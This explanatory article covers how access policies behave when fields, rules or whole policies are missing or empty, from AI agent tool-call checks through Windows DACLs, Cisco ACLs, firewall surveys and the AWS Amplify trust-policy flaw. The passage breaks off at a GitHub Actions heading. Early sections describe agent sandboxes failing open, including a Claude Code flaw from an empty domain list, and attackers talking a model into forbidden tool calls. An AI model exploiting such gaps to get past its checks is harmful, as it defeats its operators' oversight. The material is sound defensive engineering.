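# Missing and Empty Fields in AI Agent Policies, and When They Default to Allow

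## How a policy can leave something out

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions such as reading files, running commands, fetching web pages and sending messages. The agent's policy is a file or rule set that says which tools, sites, senders and files it may use. No policy of ordinary length mentions everything an agent could do, so every policy system needs an omission default, the behaviour it applies when a field, a rule, an attribute or a whole policy is absent. Some omission defaults block the action and others allow it, occasionally when the policy writer wanted the opposite. The problem has been known in computer security for half a century and still occurs. For example, a flaw in the sandbox of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, resulted from how an empty list of allowed domains was interpreted.

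### The check in front of a tool call

The model in an agent does not act directly. It writes a structured request to run a named function with particular parameters, say `send_email` with a recipient and a text, and the surrounding software runs the function. That request is a tool call. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, puts the policy check in a blocking hook that fires before every call, so that the tool does not run until a decision comes back. Claude Code has such a hook under the name `PreToolUse`, and the code editor Cursor has `beforeShellExecution`. The hook belongs to the framework, outside the model, so an attacker who talks the model into requesting a forbidden call has still not got the call past the check. (Uchibeke works for a company that sells these checks, but the architecture is common to many designs.)

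The component that evaluates the request is the policy decision point. The code that asks it and acts on the answer is the enforcement point. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a runtime for agents, writes the decision as a function:

D: T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T is the tool system, A the space of possible arguments, Σ the state of the run and P the policy. PROMPT means that the software asks for confirmation first. The author of P need not be a person. In *Sapien* (2026), a language model reads the task and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that task, and an enforcer runs only the calls that the policy allows. Whoever writes the policy, the check is only as good as what the policy contains. *Agenra* (2026) acknowledges that its monitor cannot enforce a requirement missing from the policy, even though the core of its design has machine-checked proofs.

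### Five places where something can be absent

D has to return something for every call, even when part of its input is missing. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft standard that generalises the older policy language XACML, covers all the cases. Its decision point can return Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (nothing in the policy covers the request) or Indeterminate (an error prevented a decision).

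1. No policy is loaded. The file may be in the wrong folder, or nobody wrote one. An ACAL decision point with no reference to a starting policy returns NotApplicable for every request.
2. No rule matches. The policy exists, but none of its rules covers this call. Under default deny the system refuses such a call; under default allow the call goes through. An ACAL rule whose condition is false yields NotApplicable.
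3. A field is missing from a rule. Someone wrote the rule and left part of it out. In ACAL a policy without a target matches every request, and a rule without a condition behaves as if the condition were true.
4. An attribute is missing from the request. An attribute is a fact that a rule can test, such as the caller's role or a tool's argument. ACAL treats a missing attribute as an empty collection of values, unless the policy's author has set a property called `MustBePresent`, in which case the result is Indeterminate.
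5. The decision point does not answer. It has crashed or timed out, or the network is down. A fail-closed system refuses the action and a fail-open system goes ahead. ACAL's Indeterminate covers a decision point that is running and cannot decide; if no reply arrives at all, the enforcement point has to settle the matter alone.

NotApplicable and Indeterminate are distinct from a denial, and for one kind of enforcement point, the ACAL draft leaves the behaviour after either answer undefined. Two products could therefore follow that part of the standard and start with no policy, yet one could allow a request that the other denies. Uchibeke's specification, the Open Agent Passport, requires a denial if the agent's credential is invalid, the system finds no policy for the requested capability, or the authorisation service is unavailable. Operators can switch to fail-open during development or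 migration, and the audit log records the switch.

A system can be strict in one of these places and lax in another, and a single omission default can be strict for one rule and lax for another. ACAL, for example, returns an empty collection for a missing attribute. If the caller's roles are missing, a rule that permits a call when those roles include "admin" does not apply, so it doesn't permit the call. If the recipient's domain is missing, a rule that denies calls to blocklisted domains does not apply either, and the call goes through if a broader rule permits it.

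### One allowlist, written four ways

Suppose a policy has an allowlist, a field called `allowedDomains` that lists the only sites an agent may contact. The policy's author can omit the field, set it to null, set it to an empty list, or use a wildcard. Each of these forms has two plausible readings.

| What the file contains | The restrictive reading | The permissive reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
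| No `allowedDomains` field | Nobody has approved a domain, so refuse all | Nobody has set a limit, so there is none |
| `allowedDomains: null` | The value is still to come; refuse all until then | The author has switched the limit off |
| `allowedDomains: []` | The set of permitted domains has no members | The list has no entries, so there is nothing to check |
| `allowedDomains: ["*"]` | A literal name, or a pattern for names without a dot, which matches almost nothing | Every domain |

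An empty list is more awkward than a missing field or a wildcard. An administrator might tighten a policy by deleting allowed domains, going from three to two and then to one. Each deletion reduces what the agent can reach, but if the system treats `[]` as allowing every domain, deleting the last entry opens the whole internet. A missing field doesn't have quite this problem, because a person who has never touched the setting hasn't expressed a wish about it. A wildcard at least shows that somebody typed something.

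### Granting and narrowing fields

Which reading of a missing field seems natural depends on what the field is for. Leaving out a granting field, which gives access, gives nothing, but leaving out a narrowing field, which limits access granted elsewhere, widens access.

The sample credential in Uchibeke's paper has a `capabilities` list and a `limits` section. The list includes `web.fetch`, which lets a research agent fetch web pages, and the limits include `allowed_domains`, which contains GitHub's API and the company's internal sites. Without `web.fetch`, the check refuses every fetch with the code for an unknown capability. If only `allowed_domains` is missing, the agent still has `web.fetch`, but the credential no longer contains a limit on which sites it may visit.

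The effect of deleting a limit depends on how the code compares a value with a missing limit. Uchibeke's algorithm checks a policy's rules and refuses the call if any rule's condition is true. If none is, and the call needs no approval, the algorithm allows it. One sample rule refuses a refund when the amount exceeds `max_per_tx`. In JavaScript, a greater-than comparison between a number and an undefined value returns false, so if an implementation made the comparison directly, this rule would not refuse a refund of any size. Another sample rule refuses a refund when the currency is not in a list of supported currencies. If the code treats a missing list as empty, this rule refuses every refund. Two omitted limits could therefore have opposite effects in one policy, even though the algorithm refuses the call when the whole policy is absent.

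Fields with the same name can have different types, depending on what the agent can already do. `allowedDomains` is a granting field for an agent that starts with no network access, and a narrowing field for an agent that already has a general tool for fetching pages. The two columns of the table above mostly correspond to these two assumptions about the agent's existing access.

### How software erases the difference

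Many common tools that load, store or forward a policy do not preserve the difference between a missing list and an empty one, even when the policy's designer has clearly documented that the two mean different things.

The Go programming language has two kinds of list with no entries: a nil list, which was never created, and an empty list, which was created but holds nothing. Go Wiki's *Go Code Review Comments* calls them functionally equivalent and advises programmers to avoid interfaces that distinguish them, because the distinction leads to subtle errors. When Go converts data to JSON, a text format programs commonly use to exchange settings, two options let programmers leave out list fields with no entries. According to Go's *json* (2026), the reference page for version 2 of its JSON package, `omitempty` leaves out both kinds, while `omitzero` leaves out only nil lists.

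Go's `omitempty` option can make an unset field and an empty one look the same in the output. A programmer who signs as blixt showed this on Go's issue tracker with an example that included a "Black Box", whose contents are unknown, and an "Empty Box", which contains nothing. With `omitempty`, both are written as a label with no contents field. If the field were `allowedDomains` in a policy, "no limit set" and "no domain allowed" would be written the same way. One person replied in the thread that distinguishing the two states is so confusing that it is generally a mistake. That is fair advice for most programs, but a policy format that gives the two states opposite meanings has to distinguish them.

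Updating a library can also change a null field to an empty one. Go's *encoding/json/v2 Migration Guide* notes that version 1 of the package writes a nil list as `null` and version 2 writes it as `[]`. According to the Go Blog, this changed because some programs in other languages cannot accept null where they expect a list, and most Go users in a survey preferred the empty list. If a policy engine reads `null` as "no limit" and `[]` as "nothing allowed", the upgrade would change the policy without anyone editing it.

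In Protocol Buffers (Protobuf), Google's format for passing structured data between programs, lists are called "repeated fields". Protobuf's *Application Note* states that there is no distinction between an empty repeated field and one that is not present. Numbers can also lose this distinction. Under the format's "implicit presence" rules, a program does not write out a field that holds its default value, which for a number is zero. A spending cap of 0, meaning that the agent may spend nothing, then looks the same as a cap that nobody set. If an administrator sends a partial update that lowers the cap from 50 to 0, the message omits the zero and the merged policy keeps the 50. Programmers can avoid this for a single value by marking the field `optional`, which makes the software track whether anyone has set it, but they cannot do the same for a list.

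Ordinary code does the same thing on a smaller scale. In Python, `policy.get("allowed_domains") or DEFAULT_DOMAINS` looks like a way to supply a default when the field is missing. Python counts an empty list as false, so the line also replaces a deliberate `[]` with the defaults. JavaScript's similar operator, `||`, keeps an empty list and replaces a zero or an empty string. A test on length is just as easy to write:

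```
if len(allowed) > 0 and host not in allowed:
    deny()
```

The programmer probably meant "if there is an allowlist, enforce it". With an empty allowlist, the first half of the test is false, so the code never reaches `deny()`.

### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard advice on omission. The second of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms, credited to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser, is fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." The system denies access by default and identifies the conditions under which it permits access.

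Saltzer and Schroeder give two reasons for the principle. First, in a large system, somebody will have failed to think carefully about some of the objects, and denying access to those is safer. Second, a mistake in a mechanism that grants permission tends to lock out a legitimate user, who complains, and somebody fixes it. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, a mistake tends to let someone in, and normal use may never reveal it. They apply the principle to a system's implementation as well as its outward appearance, so it would cover the length test above.

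The argument about noticing also applies to fields that narrow a permission, even in a system that is default deny overall. A policy that omits `web.fetch` makes the agent fail at its task on the first day, while one that omits only `allowed_domains` causes no failure that would reveal the omission. The argument also assumes that refusals reach someone who can repair the policy, which may not be true. *Sapien* returns a denial to the agent so that the agent can correct itself, and deliberately does not pass it to the user. This spares the user a stream of interruptions, but a policy that is too tight may then show up only as a job done slowly or badly.

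Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that their principles work best as warnings, not as absolute rules. Another of those principles, psychological acceptability, holds that people make fewer mistakes when a mechanism matches their own idea of what they want to protect. A format in which `[]` means "everything" violates this principle for anyone who reads the field as a list of what is allowed. Massacci, in *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, doubts that refusing access is still a sufficient default for connected cars and planes. This objection is strongest for agents that control physical equipment and much weaker for an agent trying to fetch a web page.

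### Windows: a null list and an empty list

Windows treats a missing access list and an empty one in opposite ways. Every protected object, such as a file, has a security descriptor, which can point to a discretionary access control list (DACL) whose entries specify who may or may not do what. Microsoft's *DACLs and ACEs* states that if an object has a DACL, Windows allows only what the entries explicitly allow and implicitly denies anyone they leave out. This is default deny, so an empty DACL denies access to everyone.

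If a Windows object has no discretionary access control list (DACL), everyone has full access to it. Microsoft's *Null DACLs and Empty DACLs (Authorization)* says the same of a null DACL, for which Windows skips the normal security check. It warns readers not to confuse a null DACL with an empty one, which gives no one access.

Windows treats a missing DACL (the list of who may access an object) as no request for protection, so it allows all access. It treats an empty DACL as a request for protection with no exceptions, so it allows none. The DACL as a whole therefore behaves like a narrowing field, although each "allow" entry inside it grants access. Microsoft's *SetSecurityDescriptorDacl function (securitybaseapi.h)* describes the function that programs use to attach a DACL, which takes one parameter for whether a DACL is present and another that points to the DACL itself. A programmer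 who passes "present" with a null pointer, perhaps because an earlier step failed to build the list, allows all access to the object, whereas a pointer to an empty list would allow none.

Microsoft's *Null DACLs and Empty DACLs* warns that a null DACL on any directory object can create a serious security risk. An older Microsoft post, *Null and Empty Discretionary Access Controls*, explains that the permissions editor is carefully designed to keep administrators out of this situation, but that other applications can easily create it. The post adds that Windows treats null and empty lists differently only when someone tries to use the object, not when a program saves the descriptor. A mistaken empty list is soon noticed because it locks users out, but a mistaken null list draws no complaints, which is the asymmetry that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

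## Firewalls: implicit rules and measured configuration errors

A firewall controls which traffic may enter or leave a network, usually by checking each packet (a small unit of data with a source and a destination address) against a list of rules. Firewall makers had to decide what missing and empty lists mean long before anyone wrote policies for AI agents. Routers from Cisco, a large maker of network equipment, let everything through when a list is empty, which is the opposite of what Windows does. Firewalls are also one of the few policy systems for which someone has counted the mistakes in real policies.

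### First match, then an implicit deny

Cisco calls its rule lists access lists. According to Cisco's *IP Access List Overview* (2006), IOS, the operating system on the company's routers, checks a packet against the entries in order and applies only the first one that matches. If no entry matches, IOS drops the packet, because every access list ends with an unwritten deny statement, called the implicit deny. A working access list therefore denies by default.

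On most platforms, an administrator can display how many packets an access list has denied, but the count leaves out those denied by the unwritten last line. Cisco therefore recommends ending the list with an explicit `deny ip any any`, which blocks the same packets but includes them in the count. Saltzer and Schroeder's argument that people notice mistaken refusals is stronger when the refusals are counted.

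### An access list that does not exist

An access list has no effect until an administrator applies it to something, such as an interface (one of the router's network connections). Creating the list and applying it are separate steps, and an administrator can do them in the wrong order:

```
interface GigabitEthernet0/1
 ip access-group BRANCH in
```

The second line tells IOS to check incoming packets against a list named BRANCH. If BRANCH does not exist, all packets pass, and the same is true if it exists but has no entries. Now suppose the administrator wants to block Telnet, an old and unencrypted remote-login service on port 23, and adds a first entry:

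```
ip access-list extended BRANCH
 10 deny tcp any any eq 23
```

The entry also activates the implicit deny. Line 10 blocks Telnet packets, the implicit deny blocks everything else, and the interface goes from passing all traffic to passing none.

| State of BRANCH | Web traffic | Telnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Undefined | Passes | Passes |
| Defined, no entries | Passes | Passes |
| One entry, denying Telnet | Blocked | Blocked |
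| Deny Telnet, then `permit ip any any` | Passes | Blocked |

If the first entry had permitted one branch office, everyone outside that office would have lost their connection. Cisco warns that this can cause "immediate access problems" and advises administrators to write the list before applying it.

Deleting entries can be more dangerous than adding them, because the failure is silent. In IOS, trying to remove one entry from an access list that has a number instead of a name deletes the whole list. The interface then refers to a list that no longer exists, so it should permit everything, even if the administrator was only trying to withdraw one permission. Cisco's *Access Control List Overview and Guidelines* recommends editing lists in a text file whose first command deletes the old version. By the same rule, this would leave the interface open until the router reads the first new entry.

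The newer IOS XE still permits all packets when the list applied to an interface is undefined. Cisco's *IPv4 ACLs*, a guide to version 17, states that the device acts as if no list had been applied. This makes some sense for a router, whose basic function is to forward traffic. As in Windows, the access list as a whole is a narrowing field.

A typing error can trigger the permissive case. On Cisco's support forum, SG (2004) asked why traffic was getting through when the access lists' implicit deny should have blocked it. A reply pointed out that one interface referred to a list called STUDENTS, while the list in SG's earlier message was called STUDENT. If that was the real configuration, the interface referred to a list that did not exist, so the router filtered nothing there.

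The rule is also easy to misremember. Vitorovic (2005), a customer support engineer, wrote from memory on the Firewall Wizards mailing list that an undefined list denies all traffic because it contains only the implicit deny. This contradicts Cisco's documentation, though it is arguably the more logical reading, and some administrators recall older releases in which empty lists did deny all traffic.

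### Details missing from a rule or a packet

Cisco's products also have defaults for fields left out of a single entry. In IOS, an address can come with a wildcard mask, which tells the router which parts of the address to ignore. If the administrator leaves out the mask, IOS assumes that every part must match, so the entry covers only one machine. On Cisco's PIX firewalls, as Wool explains in *Firewall Configuration Errors Revisited* (2009), an entry without a port number covers all ports. Omitting the mask therefore narrows an entry, while omitting the port number widens it. In a permit entry, it is safer to omit the mask than the port number. The reverse is true in a deny entry, since a deny without a mask blocks only one machine.

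Packets can also lack information that a rule tests. When a network splits a large packet into fragments, only the first fragment carries the port number. On the switches covered by Cisco's IOS XE guide, a permit entry that tests ports still matches a later fragment if the addresses and protocol fit, whatever the original packet's port was, but a deny entry that tests ports never matches one. With an exception for some TCP rules, both behaviours make the fragment more likely to get through.

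The same switches drop all packets on the affected interface when they run out of hardware capacity to store access lists, so they fail closed when they cannot load a list but fail open when the administrator forgets to define one. Their VLAN maps, which filter traffic inside a virtual local network, forward all IP packets if they contain no IP clause. Once a map has an IP clause, it drops every IP packet that no clause matches. Non-IP traffic has a separate default, decided in the same way.

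### Wool's two surveys of real rule sets

Companies guard their firewall rules closely, so data on them are scarce. Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University had access because he had led the development of a firewall auditing tool and cofounded the company behind it. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors* (2004), he examined 37 rule sets for Check Point's FireWall-1. They came from organisations in telecommunications, finance, energy, healthcare and other sectors in 2000 and 2001, and averaged 144 rules each.

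Wool did not know what each organisation wanted its firewall to do, so the study counted violations of general industry guidelines. There were 12 possible errors:

- Four concerned the firewall itself: no "stealth" rule to drop traffic addressed to it, management over insecure protocols, more than five management machines, and management from outside the network.
- Three were implicit rules. Checkboxes in FireWall-1's interface added unwritten rules that allowed a service from anywhere to anywhere. Two covered DNS, the system that looks up internet names, and one covered ICMP, which carries diagnostic messages such as pings.
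- Five concerned traffic or definitions that were too broad, such as letting any service in from outside, or letting through NetBIOS, the Windows file-sharing services that worms often attacked.

The implicit rules allowed traffic, unlike Cisco's implicit deny. In version 4.0 and earlier, the boxes that enabled these rules were ticked by default, so an administrator who left them alone had made three configuration errors.

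Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Almost 80% let any service in from outside and allowed insecure access to the firewall itself. Only one firewall had just one error.

Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, 54 from Check Point and 30 from Cisco PIX. It checked for 36 errors that could occur on either product: 21 for inbound traffic, nine for outbound, five for internal traffic and one for any rule allowing every service to every destination. More than 60% of the firewalls had such a rule. Over 80% let more than 256 addresses send email directly to the outside, and 42% let in NetBIOS.

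Both studies found more errors in more complex rule sets. The first measured complexity (RC) as the total number of rules, defined network objects, and pairs of interfaces. Its fitted line predicts about ln(RC) + 1.5 errors, or roughly 8.5 out of 12 at the average complexity of 1,121. The second study used a measure (FC) that worked for both vendors. For PIX, FC is the number of configuration lines minus 50, and for Check Point it is the number of rules multiplied by the number of interfaces, plus the number of objects. The predicted number of errors is about 8 log₁₀(FC) − 10, which gives 14 out of 36 at a complexity of 1,000 and 22 at 10,000.

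This relationship probably arises partly because Wool recorded whether each type of error occurred at all, and a rule set with 600 rules has more chances to contain one than a rule set with 20. The finding still matters because an attacker may need only one bad rule, but it doesn't show that administrators of large firewalls are more careless with each rule.

### Did better defaults reduce errors?

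In FireWall-1 version 4.1, Check Point unticked the three implicit-rule boxes by default and added a setup wizard that wrote a stealth rule and a rule dropping NetBIOS traffic. An administrator who accepted the defaults and used the wizard would avoid five of the 12 errors.

In the 2004 study, firewalls running versions 3.0 and 4.0 averaged 9.63 errors, while those running version 4.1 or its successor, NG, averaged 7.17. The drop of about two and a half errors was half of what the new defaults could have achieved. Wool thinks this is probably because upgrading preserved the old settings, so the new defaults helped only people who installed a new firewall or wrote a new policy from scratch.

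The follow-up found no significant difference between versions for either vendor. All 36 configuration errors it measured depended on rules that administrators wrote themselves, and Wool concluded that the earlier improvement had come from changes to the default settings.

This causal reading is plausible, because an unticked box creates no rule. The ranking of errors in the 2004 study also fits, since most of its firewalls ran version 4.1 or later and the four least common errors were all among the five that the changes addressed. But the older group contained only eight rule sets, against 29 in the newer group. The comparison also did not adjust for complexity, and firewalls on old versions may have had longer histories and messier rules. The new defaults and the wizard arrived together, and the article does not break down individual errors by version, which would have been the obvious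 test. The follow-up's null result is weak support, since only four of its Check Point rule sets ran version 4.0. Better defaults probably helped, but the data are too limited to estimate how much.

These samples are also a poor guide to firewalls in general. They are more than 20 years old and very small compared with the hundreds of thousands of firewalls that Wool estimated were in use. They came from organisations willing to pay for an audit, some of which already felt they had lost control of their rules, so bad configurations may be overrepresented.

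The surveys also don't show how many errors were omissions. Wool's technical report attributes one error, allowing inbound TCP traffic on all ports, to PIX administrators who often forgot the port number, but that error was among the rarest of the 36. For most of the others, counting what the firewall allowed cannot distinguish a deliberate "any" from a forgotten restriction.

### Newer measurements

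Recent industry figures also do not separate missing restrictions from rules that are explicitly too broad. *60% of firewalls fail initial compliance checks, says study* (Harme, 2025) reports that 60% of enterprise firewalls failed high-severity compliance checks when first evaluated, based on data from FireMon, which sells firewall management software. Carrier Management (2025) adds that 30% of rules in the same data were unused and that the data came from new FireMon customers.

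On home networks, a missing firewall is more likely to expose devices under IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, than under IPv4, the older one. Under IPv4, a home usually has one public address, and its router translates between that address and the private addresses of the devices inside. Outsiders cannot connect to a device unless someone has set up a port-forwarding rule, so the translation acts as an accidental default deny. Under IPv6, devices usually have publicly reachable addresses, and nothing blocks incoming connections unless the router has a firewall switched on.

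*Where Have All the Firewalls Gone?* (Rye, Levin and Beverly, 2025) reports a scan of ten likely IPv6 addresses in each of more than two billion blocks of residential address space. About 14.9 million addresses inside home networks answered, and 2.8 million of those offered at least one of the 30 services tested. The scan reached 11 times as many HP printers as the search engine Shodan finds on the IPv4 internet.

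The totals could be too high or too low. Where Rye and colleagues could compare distances, 65% of the "internal" addresses appeared to belong to the router itself. They also couldn't inspect the routers' settings, so some of the openings may have been deliberate. But they tested only ten addresses per block, which must have missed many devices. The printer comparison is the most convincing part, because a printer is clearly not a router and few people would knowingly expose theirs to the whole internet.

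In *Beyond the Horizon*, Deng, Pu and colleagues measured the effect of explicit firewall rules. Suppose a firewall judges each packet separately, without tracking connections. To let users browse the web, an administrator allows outgoing packets to port 80 and incoming packets from port 80, and discards everything else. If an attacker starts a connection from port 80, the packets match the second rule and the firewall lets them in. The researchers scanned from port 80 and from port 53, which DNS uses, and found over two million services that were unreachable from ordinary ports. One public cloud had supplied such flawed rules to its customers' virtual machines by default. A four-month experiment with decoy machines found no sign of large-scale attacks using this method.

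In the web example, the firewall is still open even though the administrator has an explicit default deny. The permit rule for returning traffic is too broad because it doesn't require the packet to belong to a connection started from inside. Some packet filters can approximate this condition for TCP. Cisco's access lists, for example, have an optional `established` keyword, and leaving it out widens the rule. An omission and an overly broad rule can therefore be the same mistake, which makes them hard for an outside observer to count separately.

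*Natural Language Interface for Firewall Configuration* (2025) describes a prototype whose "Safety Gate" rejects any rule that allows traffic from any source to any destination. Separate checks flag rules with no source or destination zone, an empty source or destination list, or no protocol, so an administrator can see which kind of mistake to fix.

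## Amazon's cloud permissions: default deny with conditions that can vanish

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage, computing power and other services, and its Identity and Access Management (IAM) system decides who may use them. IAM refuses nearly every request that no policy allows. But an IAM policy often grants access to a very large group and relies on a condition to narrow it. If the condition disappears, the whole group gets access. An Amazon development tool exposed customers' accounts in this way for several years.

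### How IAM decides

An IAM policy consists of statements written in JSON. Each statement has an effect, either Allow or Deny, and names the actions it covers. It can also have a condition, which tests attributes of the request. (Amazon calls an attribute a context key.) According to AWS (2025), the enforcement code looks at all the policies that apply to a request, with three possible results:

1. If any statement denies the request, AWS refuses it, whatever the other statements allow. This is an explicit deny.
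2. If no statement denies the request and the policies allow it, the request goes through.
3. If no statement either denies or allows the request, AWS refuses it. This is an implicit deny.

The order of the statements doesn't matter, unlike in a Cisco access list. The only exception to the implicit deny is the account's root user, who has full access by default.

The effect of a missing policy depends on its type. An identity-based policy gives permissions to a user or role, so a user without one can do nothing unless a policy on the resource grants access. A permissions boundary limits what a user or role can do. If there is no boundary, AWS treats the request as if a boundary had allowed it, but if there is one and it doesn't mention the action, AWS denies the request. Attaching a first boundary can therefore cut off access abruptly, as the first entry in a Cisco access list can.

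AWS avoids this for one kind of ceiling, the resource control policy, which limits access to an organisation's resources. When an organisation turns these policies on, AWS attaches one that allows everything and that nobody can detach, so access stays the same until somebody writes a restriction.

### What each operator returns when the attribute is absent

A condition in an Allow statement limits which requests are allowed. In a Deny statement, it limits which requests are refused, so leaving it out blocks more requests than the policy's author wanted.

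A condition can also lose its effect while still in the policy if the request lacks the attribute it tests. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* gives several ordinary reasons an attribute may be missing. The caller's IP address is absent if the request arrives through a private connection called a VPC endpoint. The time AWS issued the caller's credentials is present only if the credentials are temporary, and a tag on the caller is present only if somebody has added one.

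Each condition uses an operator, such as `StringEquals`, to compare the attribute with the values in the policy. The table shows what happens if the attribute is absent and the statement has no other condition. The rows for the two set operators, `ForAllValues` and `ForAnyValue`, follow AWS's *Single-valued vs. multivalued context keys*.

| Operator | Result when the attribute is absent | Allow statement | Deny statement |
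| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `StringEquals` | False | Does not allow | Does not deny |
| `StringNotEquals` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `StringEqualsIfExists` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `StringNotEqualsIfExists` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `ForAllValues:StringEquals` | True | Allows | Denies |
| `ForAnyValue:StringEquals` | False | Does not allow | Does not deny |
| `Null` set to `"true"` | True | Allows | Denies |
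| `Null` set to `"false"` | False | Does not allow | Does not deny |

No operator in the table is safe in both kinds of statement, just as ACAL's empty collection suited a permit rule but not a deny rule. (Cedar, a newer policy language also developed at Amazon, treats a missing attribute as an error.)

The `IfExists` variants let one policy statement cover resources that don't all have the attribute being tested. AWS gives the example of a policy that lets a user launch virtual machines of certain types. To launch one, the user also needs access to a disk image, a key pair, a security group and other resources, and AWS evaluates the statement against each of them. A disk image has no machine type, so a plain `StringLike` test fails and the user can't launch anything. With `StringLikeIfExists`, the test applies only to resources that have a machine type. The policy's author is assuming that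 the attribute is absent because it is irrelevant, and IAM can't check that assumption.

### One request, two statements

Suppose a company stores salary records in AWS and tags each caller with a team. Two statements, in simplified notation, control who can read the files:

```
Allow read  if StringEquals  team = "payroll"
Deny  read  if StringEquals  team = "contractors"
```

When an untagged contractor requests a file, both conditions are false because there is no tag to compare, so neither statement applies. If there are no other statements, the implicit deny blocks the request.

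Now suppose an older policy lets everyone with a company login read all stored files. The company was relying on the Deny statement to keep contractors out, but the untagged contractor can read the salary records.

The company could change the operator in the Deny statement to `StringEqualsIfExists`, which would block contractors and anyone without a tag. Or it could use `StringNotEquals` to deny everyone whose team is not payroll, including people with no tag. Using `StringNotEquals` in the Allow statement would be a mistake, because "allow if the team is not contractors" admits every caller whom the company forgot to tag.

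A sample policy in AWS's documentation has this weakness. It denies copying files to a storage bucket if the attribute for an encrypted connection is "false". If the attribute is absent, the condition doesn't match, so the statement doesn't deny the request. That may be harmless if AWS always supplies the attribute, but then the policy's safety depends on something outside the policy.

### Why ForAllValues is true of nothing

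Some attributes have several values. A request to create a virtual machine might carry tags named `environment` and `owner`, for instance. Let R be the set of values in the request and P the set in the policy. Then the two set operators, combined with `StringEquals`, test the following:

- `ForAllValues`: every member of R is in P, or R ⊆ P.
- `ForAnyValue`: at least one member of R is in P, or R ∩ P ≠ ∅.

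`ForAllValues` is false only if the request contains a value that doesn't match any in the policy. An empty set has no such value, so the test is true. `ForAnyValue` is true only if at least one value matches, so it is false for an empty set. Most programming languages follow the same convention. In Python, `all([])` is true and `any([])` is false. IAM treats a missing attribute as an empty set, so a missing attribute gives the same results.

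Some policies should accept a request with no tags. If a company lets staff use only approved tag names, a request with two approved tags should pass, and so should a request with one. A request with none should pass too, since it can't contain a forbidden tag.

A condition that matches when an attribute is missing is wrong if the policy's author meant to require that attribute. One of AWS's sample policies allows any caller to set up a source of log deliveries if every resource producing the logs matches an approved pattern. According to the accompanying results, a request that lists no resources also matches. AWS warns that `ForAllValues` can be overly permissive in an Allow statement, and advises against using either set operator on a single-valued attribute.

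The repair is a second test:

```
"Condition": {
  "ForAllValues:StringEquals": { "aws:TagKeys": ["environment", "owner"] },
  "Null": { "aws:TagKeys": "false" }
}
```

Setting `Null` to `"false"` requires the attribute to exist and have a value. A statement applies only if all its conditions are true. For a request without tags, the first condition is true but the second is false, so the statement doesn't allow the request.

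Adding the `Null` check to a Deny statement would make the policy weaker. AWS's *Multivalued context key examples* includes a policy that denies tagging requests unless a tag name starts with `key1`. It uses `ForAllValues:StringNotLike`, which is true when a request has no tags, so the policy denies requests without tags. With the `Null` check, it would no longer deny them. The page offers the check as a way to handle missing attributes but doesn't mention that, in these examples, it would make the policy block less.

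AWS's documentation is also inconsistent about this operator. In *IAM JSON policy elements*, a table for another Deny policy lists "No match" when the attribute is absent, although the general rule gives a match. The other two rows also reverse what the operator's definition implies, so the whole table is probably wrong. If AWS's own documentation has these results backwards, ordinary policy authors can surely make the same mistake.

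### Amplify: deleting the login deleted the condition

AWS Amplify, a framework for building web and mobile apps, sets up the cloud services an app needs, including IAM roles. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily, and its trust policy determines who may do so. Each Amplify project has one role for signed-in users and another for those who haven't signed in.

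Amplify uses Amazon Cognito for sign-in, a service that many AWS customers share. Each customer's users belong to an identity pool with its own ID. Datadog Security Labs' *Amplified exposure* (2024) explains that a safe trust policy names Cognito as the trusted party and includes a condition requiring the customer's pool ID. Only this condition, a narrowing field, distinguishes the customer's own users from everyone else's.

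When a developer created a project, the roles' trust policies had the effect Deny. When the developer added Amplify's authentication component, Amplify changed the effect to Allow and added the condition. When the developer later removed the component, Amplify deleted the condition and left the Allow:

| State of the project | Effect | Condition | Who could take on the role |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
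| New | Deny | None | Nobody through Cognito |
| Authentication added | Allow | Pool ID and sign-in status | Users of that pool |
| Authentication removed | Allow | None | Anyone in the world |

The first and last policies differ by one word. Restoring the original Deny would have been enough to keep the role closed.

Affected customers told Datadog Security Labs that they had usually removed the component because they were switching from Amplify's built-in login to another one. Amplify didn't warn them that removing it opened the roles. The roles kept their permissions, which for some Datadog customers included full access to a storage or data-streaming service. NIST, the US standards agency, lists the flaw as CVE-2024-28056 in its vulnerability database and notes that an outsider could not trigger it, since only an authorised AWS user could remove the component.

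This variant affected projects where someone had removed authentication using a version of Amplify's command-line tool built between August 2019 and January 2024. Amplify Studio, the graphical version, had the same flaw. The researchers also found an older variant that required no removal. Versions of the command-line tool built between 3 July 2018 and 8 August 2019 created roles with a condition on whether the user had signed in but none on the pool ID. Signing in to any pool satisfied the condition, so these roles were open to everyone from the start. Amplify's developers ended this variant with a change they made for another reason. Datadog suspects that Studio had it too but couldn't confirm this.

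The researchers first tested over 8,000 role identifiers from public code. More than 90% of the vulnerable roles had similar names, which led the researchers to Amplify. Three vulnerable roles belonged to AWS. Datadog didn't publish the total number of vulnerable roles, and nobody knows how many existed over the years.

Datadog reported the first variant on 9 January 2024, and AWS released a corrected command-line tool, version 12.10.1, that night. The correction stopped Amplify from creating more open roles but did nothing for those that already existed. AWS therefore changed two services that every customer uses:

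- On 28 February, the Security Token Service (STS), which issues the temporary credentials for a role, began refusing requests from other AWS accounts if the trust policy named Cognito and had no condition.
- On 29 February, IAM began refusing to create such trust policies.

The first change still left the older variant usable, because its policies had a condition. AWS extended the STS check to those policies on 8 April, a week before it and Datadog made the flaw public. AWS's *CVE-2024-28056* (2024) describes the final STS rule as requiring a condition on the specific pool. This is good evidence that checking only whether a condition exists is not enough.

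The STS rule protects old, uncorrected policies, but only against pools in other accounts. According to Datadog Security Labs, a pool in the customer's own account could still give someone a role they shouldn't have.

### GitHub Actions: the missing subject

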